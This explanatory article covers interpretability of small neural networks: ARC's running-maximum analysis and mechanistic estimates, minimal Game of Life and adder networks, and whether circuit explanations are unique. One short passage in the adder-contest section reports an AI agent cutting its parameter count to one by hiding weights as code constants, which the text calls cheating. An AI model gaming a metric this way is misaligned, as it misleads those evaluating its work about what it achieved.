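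For XOR, every network in a small box around a good solution was also perfect. Here, the inputs can come arbitrarily close to a tie, so a perfect network must satisfy two equations exactly, one for positive x₁ and one for negative x₁. The perfect networks still form a large family, with eight free directions out of ten, but a small step in almost any direction breaks one of the equations and causes errors. Gradient descent gets very close to this family but doesn't reach it. The remaining errors hardly affect the loss because they occur only where the two numbers, and therefore the two outputs, are nearly equal.

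For three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries in the trained weights to avoid checking every case separately. The analysis led to a hand-built network with an error rate of 0.01%, compared with 1.5% for the trained one. ARC credits correspondence with Michael Sklar for this construction.

### Ten numbers: a running maximum from two neurons

The network for ten numbers is too complicated to analyze case by case, so ARC looked for small groups of neurons that depend little on the rest. Neurons 2 and 4 form such a group (ARC numbers them from 0 to 15). After rescaling, their weights are close to 0, 1 and −1. If n₂ and n₄ are their current values and x is the next number, their new values are approximately

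- neuron 2: σ(n₂ + n₄)
- neuron 4: σ(x − n₂ − n₄)

What these compute follows from the identity

σ(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

If a is larger than b, both sides are a − b, and otherwise both are 0. The sum of the two neurons before a step, m = n₂ + n₄, is never negative. After the step, neuron 2 is m and neuron 4 is max(x, m) − m, where x is the new number, so their sum is max(x, m). The sum starts at zero, so it always equals the largest number so far, or zero if all of them have been negative. Neuron 2 alone holds this maximum from one step earlier, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it.

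Three more neurons build on this pair:

- neuron 7: σ(n₂ + n₄ − x)
- neuron 6: σ(n₂ − x)
- neuron 1: σ(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x)

By the same identity, neuron 7 equals the running maximum minus the latest number. Neuron 6 also equals a maximum minus the latest number, but its maximum leaves out the number just before the latest, because neuron 2 is a step behind. In neuron 1, the difference n₆ − n₇ corrects the maximum so that it leaves out the number two places before the latest. The table lists the values of the five neurons at each step of the sequence 3, 8, 5, 1.

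| New number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neurons 2 + 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

After the last number, neuron 7 is 8 − 1 = 7. Neuron 1 leaves out the 8, so its maximum is 5 and its value is 5 − 1 = 4. The maximum changes only when the largest number is left out, and it then becomes the second-largest. A network with such a "leave-one-out" maximum for every position could therefore compute the position of the largest number and the value of the second-largest.

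ARC built a network on this principle that uses 22 hidden neurons to form all ten leave-one-out maxima and reaches 99% accuracy. The post does not fully explain the last step, which goes from the value of the second-largest number to its position. Part of the 1% error may arise because the running maximum starts at zero. In 11 cases out of 1,024, fewer than two of the ten random numbers are positive. The second-largest is then negative, and a leave-one-out maximum that cannot go below zero loses its value.

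The hand-built network has 726 parameters by the formula above, while the trained network has 432, so the hand-built network's higher accuracy does not show that training found poor weights for a network of that size. How small a hand-built network can be compared with a trained one is a separate question.

The trained weights match the hand-built construction only in part. Five trained neurons have weights close to whole numbers that a person might have chosen, a closer match than in the two-number network. But ARC says it has not found how most of the trained neurons correspond to those in the construction. Most of the other eleven have many strong connections instead of a few. Rescaling and reordering neurons cannot explain this, because neither changes how many weights are zero. ARC also ignored the small differences between the trained weights and whole numbers, and the resulting errors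 grow as one neuron's formula builds on another's.

### Deducing the accuracy from the weights

ARC does not consider a construction with 99% accuracy, derived partly from the trained weights, a good explanation of a network with 95.3% accuracy. By its standard, someone who understands the network should be able to deduce its accuracy from the weights at least as precisely as they could measure it by running random sequences with the same amount of computation. ARC calls the deduced value a mechanistic estimate. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that a method of this kind exists for every network, provided that it receives suitable advice about the network's structure.

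ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its rule of thumb is that one may not assume that unchecked cases resemble checked ones. In a 2026 overview of ARC's work, one of its researchers also applies this rule inside the network. If two neurons are correlated on 100 random inputs, one may not assume that they are correlated in general.

Random sampling is hard to beat as a way to estimate a network's accuracy. If the true accuracy is p, an estimate from N random sequences has an average squared error of p(1 − p)/N. For the 432-parameter network, 1,000 sequences typically give the accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points, and 10,000 to within 0.2. This requires no knowledge of how the network works.

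The two-number network passes the test easily. The band calculation takes a few operations and gives the error rate almost exactly, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of pairs to be as precise. For three numbers, ARC's estimates roughly match sampling.

ARC also uses a second measure, surprise accounting, to decide whether an explanation is complete. Each check with an unpredictable result counts as surprise, measured in bits. Finding out a sign costs 1 bit, and finding that two numbers agree to one part in 2,048 costs 11. For the two-number network ARC counts about 40 bits:

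- 10 for the signs of the parameters
- 4 for whether each entry of W is larger or smaller than 1, ignoring its sign
- 4 for which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions outside the bands
- 22 for the two near-equalities inside the bands

An explanation is complete if the total is no higher than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting the weights, and ARC thinks 40 bits is plausibly low enough. ARC seems to have counted four of these bits twice. Outside the bands, the ratio of the two coefficients is one of the entries of W, ignoring its sign, so comparing the coefficients repeats an earlier check. The corrected total would be 36, which strengthens ARC's conclusion.

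Checking region by region stops working in deeper networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The list of checks would soon contain far more bits than the weights.

The 22-neuron construction fails the test badly. Its accuracy of 99%, used as an estimate of the trained network's accuracy, is off by 3.7 percentage points. Testing the trained network on about 33 random sequences would typically give an equally good estimate. Even a closer match would not be enough, because ARC requires a method to work on average over networks trained from different seeds. A version of this requirement that takes less compute is to add enough noise to the trained weights to change the accuracy noticeably, then estimate the accuracy of each noisy copy. The construction's accuracy stays at 99% however the trained weights change, so it can't show which copies got worse. Passing the test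 would require knowing how the eleven unexplained neurons and all the small deviations from whole numbers affect the answers.

This standard is demanding and measures something slightly different from what most interpretability researchers want. *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation to be as large as the network and as hard for people to understand, as long as an algorithm can use it. ARC says that "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach. The partial results still hold despite the failed test. Neurons 2 and 4 compute a running maximum to a good approximation, although nobody has yet turned that into an estimate of the network's accuracy. The test shows how much a partial reading can leave out, which comparing accuracies of 95.3% and 99% would not reveal.

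### Attempts on the 432-parameter network

ARC ended its post with a public challenge to find an estimate for the ten-number network that matches sampling. Two readers took it up in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One of them described neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 with a single formula. Before the new number is added in, each neuron's total is roughly

aM + b · max(S, 0)

where M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest so far, and a and b depend on how long ago the largest one arrived. The formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation in these totals, though only about 95% in some subsets. For neurons 1, 6 and 7 it fits ARC's derivation well, because a leave-one-out maximum equals M unless it leaves out the largest number, when it equals S. The reader had not yet examined ten of the other neurons and did not know how the network keeps track of the position of the second-largest number.

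The other reader, Martin Keane, worked on that question. Disabling almost any part of the network greatly reduced its accuracy, so the densely connected neurons are needed. Keane found that the hidden values follow a spiral as the sequence goes on. The angle along the spiral encodes a position, and the output weights convert the angle into an answer. A smaller shift, about a quarter of the size, separates sequences where the largest number comes before the second-largest from those where it comes after. Nothing in ARC's description of the 22-neuron construction suggests a spiral, so if Keane is right, the trained network may store positions differently.

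Another commenter asked whether Keane could turn this into an estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which neurons are on at each step. Given that information, every step is linear, so the steps can be multiplied into a single matrix for each pair of positions. Keane was unsure whether this met the request, and the thread contains no accuracy estimate.

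When Keane set all the numbers except the largest two to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100%. An account of how the network handles two nonzero numbers would therefore predict no errors. The 4.7% error rate must come from interference by the other eight numbers, so an estimate has to include them.

ARC's later work has mostly concerned networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output by calculating how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer, without running any inputs. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their best methods outperform sampling by a factor of about 10 to 100. The 432-parameter network differs from these networks in three ways:

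- It is trained. The method starts from normal distributions and tracks the simplest deviations from them, but ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) explains that more complicated deviations can become important in trained networks.
- It is narrow, with 16 hidden neurons. Wu and colleagues list narrow networks as an open problem even when the weights are random.
- It is recurrent. *Competing with sampling* predicts that recurrent networks will be much harder, because they use the same weights again at every step.

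ARC has also launched a public contest to improve the estimates, but again for random networks. As of November 2026, ARC's blog listed no further post on the AlgZoo networks. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He thinks good explanations of trained networks very likely exist, but sees a less than 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the networks.

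## The smallest network that can be built and the smallest that training finds

ARC's hand-built network for ten numbers was larger than the trained one, but for the Game of Life and for adding long numbers, the hand-built networks are smaller.

An architecture can express a task if some choice of weights solves it. The task is learnable only if training also finds such weights, which depends on the starting weights, the optimizer and the training examples as well as the architecture.

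### A 25-parameter network for the Game of Life

The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that all update at once. A cell will be alive at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbors are alive, or if it is alive now and exactly two are. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, wrote down a ReLU network for this rule. If n is the number of living neighbors and c is 1 for a living cell and 0 for a dead one, its hidden neurons compute

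a = σ(n + 0.1c − 3)

b = σ(n + c − 2)

r = σ(b − 10a)

| Cell now | Living neighbors | a | b | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dead | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dead | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| dead | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| alive | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| alive | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| alive | 3 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| alive | 4 | 1.1 | 3 | 0 |

r is correct in all 18 possible cases. An output neuron then turns r into a number very close to 0 or 1. The network uses the same 25 parameters for every cell on the board.

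Springer and Kenyon trained 64 networks of this architecture on a million random boards each, and 3 of them learned the rule. More than half learned it when each hidden layer had three times as many neurons, for a total of 85 parameters. None of the minimal networks learned to predict two steps ahead. For three or more steps, at most half of the networks succeeded, even at 24 times the minimal width.

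Small changes to the starting weights could make training fail. When Springer and Kenyon flipped the sign of one weight in a random start that had led to a solution and trained again, about 20% of runs failed. When they flipped one sign in the finished solution instead, about 90% failed. The minimal network's success rate also depended on the boards, rising to 14% when 35% of the cells were alive. Springer and Kenyon suspect that boards of roughly this density contain the most examples of the decisive cases, those with two or three living neighbors.

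### Why spare neurons help

Springer and Kenyon explain their results with the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018. According to this hypothesis, training succeeds when some small part of the network happens to start with suitable weights, and a larger network contains more such parts.

A rough calculation shows how much this could help. The network of triple width has six neurons in its first hidden layer and three in its second, so it contains 45 subnetworks of the minimal shape (15 pairs times 3). If each had an independent 3 in 64 chance of succeeding, at least one would succeed in 88% of runs, but the subnetworks overlap, so their chances are not independent. With three separate copies of the minimal network, at least one would succeed in only 13% of runs, well below the measured rate.

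The same spare neurons make the trained network differ from the minimal design, because they can end up dead, duplicated or canceling one another. Finding Springer and Kenyon's three hidden neurons in a trained network with nine would require removing or merging the spare ones first, and the result might still be a different solution.

### Minimal networks that do learn

Networks can also learn the Game of Life without spare neurons. Bibin and Dereventsov (2024), in *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*, trained minimal networks in batches of 100 runs with ten optimizers, tuning the learning rate (the size of the training steps) for each. With ReLU, between 3% and 29% of runs succeeded, depending on the optimizer and the training boards, compared with 47% to 99% when the first hidden layer used tanh.

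Ahmed and Davis (2026) compared ten activation functions in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*. ReLU and tanh each failed in all 16 runs. A ReLU with a trainable slope for negative inputs succeeded in 124 of 128 runs, and a trainable quadratic function succeeded in all 128. Ahmed and Davis argue that ReLU suits the task badly because its output never falls as its input grows, whereas a cell lives only when its number of live neighbors is in a middle range. A ReLU neuron also has zero gradient when it is off, so gradient descent can't correct it then, which may be why a slope for negative inputs helps so much.

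The two studies' results for tanh differ sharply, probably because the studies used different output layers and Bibin and Dereventsov tuned the learning rate more thoroughly. Success rates like these therefore depend on the whole training setup, and a low rate does not prove that a network is too small to learn the task.

Even the minimal design is not unique. In Bibin and Dereventsov's ReLU construction, one neuron switches on when the 3 × 3 patch around a cell contains too few living cells, whereas Springer and Kenyon's neuron b switches on when the patch contains enough.

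### A contest for the smallest adder

Dimitris Papailiopoulos's *AdderBoard* (2026) is a public contest to build the smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers. A transformer represents each token in a sequence, such as a digit, as a list of numbers. An operation called attention adds to each list a weighted average of information from other positions. A small feedforward network, similar to those discussed so far, then processes each list separately.

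An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. It must produce the answer one digit at a time, taking each digit back in as input for the next. The code around the model must be generic, so a program that pairs up digits or keeps track of carries outside the network does not qualify. Papailiopoulos keeps separate tables for trained networks, whose weights come from a general-purpose learning algorithm, and for hand-coded ones.

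The contest grew out of a test of two AI coding agents, which trained adders with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. Several participants then noticed that accuracy dropped sharply below about 800 parameters, but by April 2026 the smallest trained entry had 62 parameters and the smallest hand-coded one had 10, both with 100% accuracy.

Networks outside that table have since beaten both records. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026; Claude is an AI model) describes a trained adder with 57 parameters. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports that an AI agent built an adder with 5 parameters, and gives the previous best as 10, or 6, which is disputed.

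Unlike the Game of Life experiments, the two tables compare different architectures. They show only how small a network people have managed to build or train so far, not how often training fails on a network that could do the task.

### Why a hand-coded adder is hard to learn

*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes a hand-coded network that has 36 parameters by its creator's count and never handles carries. Attention scales each digit by its power of ten and adds the results, so a single number inside the network represents the whole sum. To choose the next digit, the network compares this number with each candidate digit plus a half and picks the nearest.

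For 27 + 15, the sum is 42, or 4.2 tens. The distances to 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 are 0.7, 0.3 and 1.3, so the network writes 4, subtracts 40 and continues with the remainder. (The last digit needs a small correction, because 2 is equally far from 1.5 and 2.5.)

The design uses double precision because the usual 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven digits, too few for an 11-digit sum. Its creator doubts that training could find this solution, since hardly anyone trains in double precision and the very large outputs would make training unstable. According to *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, about ten parameters should be enough in theory, but three of them have to be in the ratio 0.01 to 0.1 to 1, which is hard to learn.

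Zarechnev and Claude report that their trained network works differently. Its feedforward part has two hidden neurons that detect carries, and the network failed with only one.

### What counts as a parameter

AdderBoard counts a tied parameter, a weight that the network uses in several places, only once. It does not count fixed position codes, the numbers that mark each digit's place in the sequence. A parallel contest has stricter rules and counts frozen parameters and most other stored numbers, according to Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*.

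Such choices can change a total a great deal:

| Adder | Counting rule | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded design described above | Every nonzero weight | 95 |
| The same | Leaving out weights that only copy a value | 36 |
| Zarechnev and Claude's | Tied weights once | 57 |
| The same | One shared matrix counted for each of its three uses | 77 |
| Ganesan's | Including constants in the program code | 5 |
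| The same | Leaving those constants out | 1 |

The last row comes from an attempt to cheat. Ganesan's agent got the parameter count down to one within minutes by moving four weights into the code as constants. Ganesan then tightened the rule.

Fixed values can also contain results from earlier training runs, which the parameter count then leaves out. Zarechnev and Claude's 74-parameter model learned position codes that lie on a spiral, with a radius of 3.56 and a rise of 0.17 per step. In the smaller models they fixed these values at 3.5 and 0.15, so they no longer counted them as parameters. They also placed the ten digits on a circular arc, which takes 3 parameters instead of the 20 in a full table.

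Zarechnev and Claude estimate that training takes 1.43 times as many parameters as hand-coding, because they compare their 57-parameter trained network with hand-coded designs of 36 to 40 parameters. The ratio is 5.7 if the comparison is with the 10-parameter entry, and neither ratio measures a fixed overhead of gradient descent.

### Changing the training examples

Zarechnev and Claude also made training much more reliable. Long chains of carries, as in 9999999999 + 1, are very rare in random sums, so the two added extra examples with long carries. At first, the program removed these examples when accuracy rose. Accuracy then fell, the program put them back, and the cycle repeated. Zarechnev and Claude then switched to a fixed schedule that began with many more carry examples (a setting of 0.8 instead of 0.3) and phased them out.

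They report that the share of successful seeds rose from about 10% to 100%. The 100% figure comes from three seeds, and the model had also shrunk from 75 to 74 parameters. If the true success rate were still 10%, the chance of three successes in a row would be 1 in 1,000, so the improvement is very likely real. But if the true rate were 50%, the chance would be 1 in 8, so three seeds are too few to show that the rate is near 100%. The new method changed both the mix of examples and their order, and either could be responsible for the improvement.

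### A solution nobody designed

In *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition*, Casey Primozic describes training a 422-parameter network to add two 8-bit binary numbers. In many first-layer neurons, the trained weights roughly doubled from one bit to the next and were similar for both numbers. Primozic had expected a chain of logic gates that adds one pair of bits at a time and passes on the carry.

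Suppose the weights are 1, 2, 4 and 8, starting from the lowest bit. For the inputs 0011 and 0110, the neuron's total is then 3 + 6 = 9, which is their sum, so no carry is needed. A digital-to-analog converter, the circuit that turns digital audio into a voltage, works the same way.

The network still has to turn the sum back into bits. As the sum grows, its lowest bit changes at every step, the next at every second step, and so on, so each bit follows a square wave. The first layer's activation function rises and falls, which produces waves of different lengths, and the later layers combine and sharpen them.

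None of the neurons are ReLUs. The first layer uses Ameo, a wave-shaped function that Primozic invented, and the others use tanh. Ameo makes this solution unusually easy, so a ReLU network might well learn another. Several times during training, Primozic also rounded weights that were close to simple values, which accounts for some of the round numbers.

With the decimal adders it was the other way round. The hand-designed network holds the whole sum in one number, while the trained one apparently detects carries.

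### A construction that training reached

Lee and Ye (2023), in *Data Topology-Dependent Upper Bounds of Neural Network Widths*, report that gradient descent converged to their own construction. Their networks output 1 inside a given shape and 0 outside it. For a triangle, three first-layer neurons measure the distance from a point to each side. Lines from an inside point to the corners cut the triangle into three smaller ones, so

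½ × side × distance, added over the three sides

equals the triangle's area wherever the point is. If the point is outside, at least one distance is negative. The ReLU replaces it with zero, and the sum becomes larger than the area. A second-layer neuron subtracts a multiple of this excess from 1, so its output is 1 inside the triangle and drops to 0 a short way outside.

Lee and Ye trained one network on a shape made of two triangles and another on a hexagon with a pentagonal hole. In both, the boundaries of the first-layer neurons settled along the edges of the shape, as in the construction. But the outcome depended heavily on the starting weights. When Lee and Ye compared several initializations, they set the weights by hand in the one meant to reach the construction. The experiment shows that gradient descent can reach the construction from a suitable start, but not that it usually will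 from a random one.

### Programs that training does not find

A network can also fit its training examples without learning the algorithm its designer had in mind. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a programming language and a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. One of the tasks is to compute parity (whether a sequence of bits contains an odd number of ones), which for two bits is the same as XOR.

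Two kinds of program can compute whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s. A sequential program moves along the sequence one position per layer and flips its answer at every 1. A counting program adds up the 1s in a single layer and then looks up whether the total is odd. The networks compiled from these programs made no mistakes.

Shaw and colleagues then trained transformers on sequences of up to 20 bits and tested them on sequences of 21 to 40 bits. The trained networks got some of the longer sequences right, but failed when a sequence had more ones than any training example. A counting program whose lookup table stops at 20 fails in the same way. In its stripped-down form, the sequential program has 7 rules and the counting program has 31, so training did not favor the program with fewer rules, though it may have favored the one with fewer layers.

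The result changed when Shaw and colleagues used more detailed training targets. They trained only the feedforward part, to reproduce the program's intermediate values at every step, and compiled the other weights. With a sequential program that uses relative positions, the network then worked at every length they tested. Gradient descent could learn this algorithm's steps from the intermediate values, but did not find them from inputs and answers alone.

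Greater depth did not solve the problem either. On SCAN, a test of translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, the compiled program is always right but needs up to 512 layers. Shaw and colleagues trained transformers with as many as 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers, and all did poorly on the hardest test sets.

Two theorems in *ALTA* connect these failures to the training data. *ALTA* calls a program minimal for a training set if removing any rule, or any condition in a rule, would change an answer on that set. Both theorems cover training on intermediate values with a penalty on large weights. If the program is minimal, changing any single compiled weight in the feedforward part increases the penalized loss. If the program is not minimal, at least one weight can change without increasing that loss. Even when the program is minimal, training may never reach the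 compiled weights.

The full counting program is larger than necessary for sequences of up to 20 bits, because its rules for 21 or more ones are never used. A trained network can therefore differ from the program in the weights that encode those rules and still run the same algorithm on every sequence it was trained on.

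## Tests of whether one trained network has one explanation

The earlier comparisons asked how many sets of weights can do one job. One can also hold the weights fixed and ask how many mechanisms they support. Suppose someone adds the two hand constructions for XOR together, which gives a network with four hidden neurons:

f = a − 2b + c + d

where

- a = σ(x₁ + x₂)
- b = σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- c = σ(x₁ − x₂)
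- d = σ(x₂ − x₁)

The network outputs 0, 2, 2 and 0 on the four XOR inputs, so a cut-off of 0.5 labels them all correctly. If we delete c and d, construction A remains and still labels every input correctly. If we delete a and b instead, construction B remains and does the same. So there are two good candidates for how this network computes XOR, even though we know all its weights.

### Circuits and circuit error

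In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a trained network has only one explanation. They trained small networks on Boolean functions such as XOR so that they could list every candidate explanation. They then counted how many candidates passed the tests that interpretability researchers normally use.

One common strategy is to find the relevant part of the network, called a circuit, and then interpret it. To judge a circuit, researchers switch off the rest of the network and measure how far the circuit's outputs are from the full network's. This difference is the circuit error. For yes-or-no answers, it can be the share of inputs on which the two disagree.

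The four-neuron network has 16 subsets of hidden neurons, and six of them have a circuit error of zero. Four contain both a and b, with or without c and d. The other two contain c and d but not a, with or without b. Only two of the six circuits have no superfluous neurons, {a, b} and {c, d}, and they share no neurons.

A circuit still needs an interpretation, and one circuit can have several. In the circuit {a, b}, neuron a is positive when at least one input is 1, so it looks like "or", and b looks like "and". The output could be "a and not b" or "exactly one of a and b". These differ only when a is off and b is on, which never happens on the four inputs. We can also treat a neuron that is off as "true" instead of "false", which turns "or" into "neither". With two choices for each neuron and two for the output, this circuit has eight interpretations.

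### Interchange interventions

The opposite strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for the place where the network carries it out. For XOR, the algorithm might be

- p = x₁ or x₂
- q = x₁ and x₂
- answer = p and not q

An interchange intervention tests the hypothesis that, in construction A, neuron a carries p and neuron b carries q. Researchers run the network on one input, replace a neuron's value with its value on another input, and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

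For example, when A runs on (1, 0) with b set to 1, its value on (1, 1), the output is 1 − 2 = −1, so the label is 0. In the algorithm, p stays 1 and q becomes 1, so the answer is also 0. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree. Each neuron has 16 pairs of inputs, which gives 32 swaps in total, and the accuracy is 100%.

An algorithm that ends with "exactly one of p and q" agrees with the network in only 30 cases. For example, if we run the network on (0, 0) and take b from (1, 1), the network's label is 0 but this algorithm's answer is 1. So swaps can distinguish two algorithms that give the same answer on every ordinary input.

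Swap tests are less good at showing where a value is stored. If we split b into two identical neurons, b₁ and b₂, the network becomes a − b₁ − b₂. We can then claim that q is in b₁, in b₂, or in both together, and all three claims pass all 16 swaps for q.

### The counts for XOR

In one small network trained on XOR, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behavior perfectly. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500 circuit-interpretation pairs. When they started from algorithms instead, they found 159 perfect mappings onto the network's neurons.

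These numbers probably overstate the variety. As the small examples show, two interpretations may differ only in which state of a neuron counts as "true", and two circuits may differ only in a neuron that has no effect. But circuits as different as {a, b} and {c, d} can pass the same test.

Larger networks tend to have more explanations. A set of n hidden neurons has 2ⁿ subsets, and adding a neuron that does nothing doubles the number of working circuits, since each circuit works with or without that neuron. Changing the Boolean function or the training conditions changed the number of explanations but did not make them unique in general. Méloux and colleagues also found more than one circuit in a network trained on images of handwritten digits.

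### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. The pragmatic one is to give up uniqueness and require only that an explanation predict the network's behavior and show how to change it.

Interventions can rule out an explanation that predicts a network's answers well. Deleting neuron a from the four-neuron network leaves outputs of 0, 1, 1 and −2, which still give the right labels. The explanation that the network runs on {a, b} alone predicts the answers well, but it wrongly implies that the network would fail without a. A better, unambiguous explanation is that the network contains two mechanisms in parallel.

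Another response is to make the tests stricter. In the network with b₁ and b₂, a stricter test can replace p and q at the same time. If the network runs on (1, 0) with both values taken from (1, 1), the algorithm's answer is 0. If q is supposed to be in b₁ alone, the network computes 2 − 1 − 0 = 1, which is the wrong label. If q is supposed to be in both neurons, it computes 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. Only the last of the three claims, that q is in both neurons, passes. Méloux and colleagues also point to a framework that requires an explanation to pass several complementary tests.

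Stricter tests help only if the mapping between network and algorithm is restricted too. In the examples, one neuron or a pair of neurons stands for one value, but researchers often allow more flexible mappings that spread a value over many neurons. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that, with no restriction on the mapping, any network can be matched to any algorithm. We then learn nothing about the network from a perfect score, because the mapping itself can carry out the algorithm's computation.

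### The same question in language models

Networks with a handful of neurons may be a special case, and in 2026 several groups looked for multiple explanations in language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, 2026) tested GPT-2 on indirect object identification, a standard task. The model reads a sentence in which John and Mary visit a store and John hands over a drink. The sentence stops before the recipient's name, and the model should supply "Mary". They searched for a set of connections that could do this with all others set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections.

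The two resulting circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both get every example right. They share 96, or 4.1% of all the connections in either. (Two random selections of these sizes would share about 46.)

It is less clear that GPT-2 normally uses both circuits. When Chen and colleagues removed one circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to about 46%, roughly what guessing between the two names would give, even though more than 90% of the other circuit remained. A search that can switch off 96% of a network's connections could produce a mechanism that works in isolation but plays little part in the intact network. Chen and colleagues nevertheless regard the multiple circuits as part of the model's normal operation.

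Circuits with different connections can also work the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for one copying task, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

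As a control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules that used different components, and their method detected the difference. They conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits, partly by chance. This may not always hold, since the alternative circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not functionally interchangeable.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) returns to exhaustive enumeration but limits it to 12 neurons at a time, which have 4,096 subsets. The models answered two-step questions, such as naming the villain in the story whose hero is Simba. Giving 12 selected neurons the values they take when the question asks only for the hero could change the preferred answer from "Scar" to "Simba". This kind of change occurred in 28 of 32 combinations of model and question, and in 17 of those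 28, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to cause it.

In a separate experiment, two interventions on the same neurons gave different results. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. Replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions also did almost nothing, because the values hardly varied between questions. The model depended on the neurons being on, but Yavuz found no sign that they carried anything specific to the question. The zeroing result alone would have looked like good evidence that they store facts about capitals.

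All these conclusions depend on assumptions about the intervention, for instance that the selected components account for every causal pathway. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should state such assumptions whenever they make causal claims.

### A dispute over group multiplication

Researchers have disagreed about the mechanism even when studying the same kind of network on the same task, which was to combine permutations. A permutation is a rearrangement of items, and applying two in sequence gives a third. Five items have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 pairs to combine. This task and modular addition are both examples of group multiplication, and in both cases the network has a separate input for each possible value and a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons.

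Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. One can assign a matrix to each permutation in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. Mathematicians call such an assignment a representation. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices for the inputs a and b.
2. Multiply them to get the matrix for ab.
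3. For each possible answer c, multiply by the matrix that undoes c and add up the diagonal entries of the result. This sum, the trace, is highest when c = ab.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), so the known cosine solution is a special case. For permutations of five items, the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely used two representations. One uses 4 × 4 matrices, and the other assigns each permutation 1 or −1, depending on whether it consists of an even or odd number of swaps. The traces of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's 120 outputs. Keeping only that part of the outputs reduced the test loss by 70%.

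Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same setup and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except with the numbers 1 and −1. In their account, neurons check simple facts about the combined permutation, such as whether it sends item 5 to place 1. If the permutation applied first sends item 5 to place i, and the other moves whatever is in place j to place 1, then item 5 ends up in place 1 exactly when i = j.

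To compare i with j, the neuron assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places. Its total input is the number for j minus the number for i, which is zero only if they match. Of the 25 combinations of i and j, 5 match and give zero, 10 give a positive total and 10 a negative one. The ReLU removes the negative totals, so this neuron misses half of the mismatches, and another neuron with the signs reversed detects them. When either is on, the network favors answers that do not send item 5 to place 1. There are 25 such facts to check, and together they determine the answer. (The permutations that share one of these facts form a coset, hence the title.)

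The outputs didn't settle the matter because, for the 4 × 4 matrices, the trace in step 3 equals the number of items that ab and c send to the same place, minus 1. A network that counts these items therefore produces the same pattern of outputs as one that multiplies matrices and takes the trace. The two accounts differ in the computations inside the network.

Stander and colleagues tested their account by changing the networks. If a zero total means "match" and anything else means "no match", replacing the ReLU with the absolute value should help, because the ReLU turns negative totals into zero and so hides some mismatches. Across 128 networks, the replacement lowered the average loss from about two millionths to less than a trillionth. Reversing the signs of both inputs' contributions left accuracy at 100%, but reversing only one reduced it to 0%. These results fit their account well,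 while the matrix account does not predict the improvement with the absolute value.

### Turning the explanations into guarantees

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both sides had described real properties of the weights but had missed how the neurons work together. In their account, each permutation's 4 × 4 matrix rearranges five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space the same way the permutation rearranges the items. Each neuron compares two of these points, using numbers like the 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 above.

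The other accounts leave out that all 25 comparisons are present and use the same list of numbers. Changing the inputs therefore only changes which neuron makes which comparison. The sum over all the neurons depends only on how the candidate answer differs from the right one, so if the idealized network is right for one pair of permutations, it is right for every pair.

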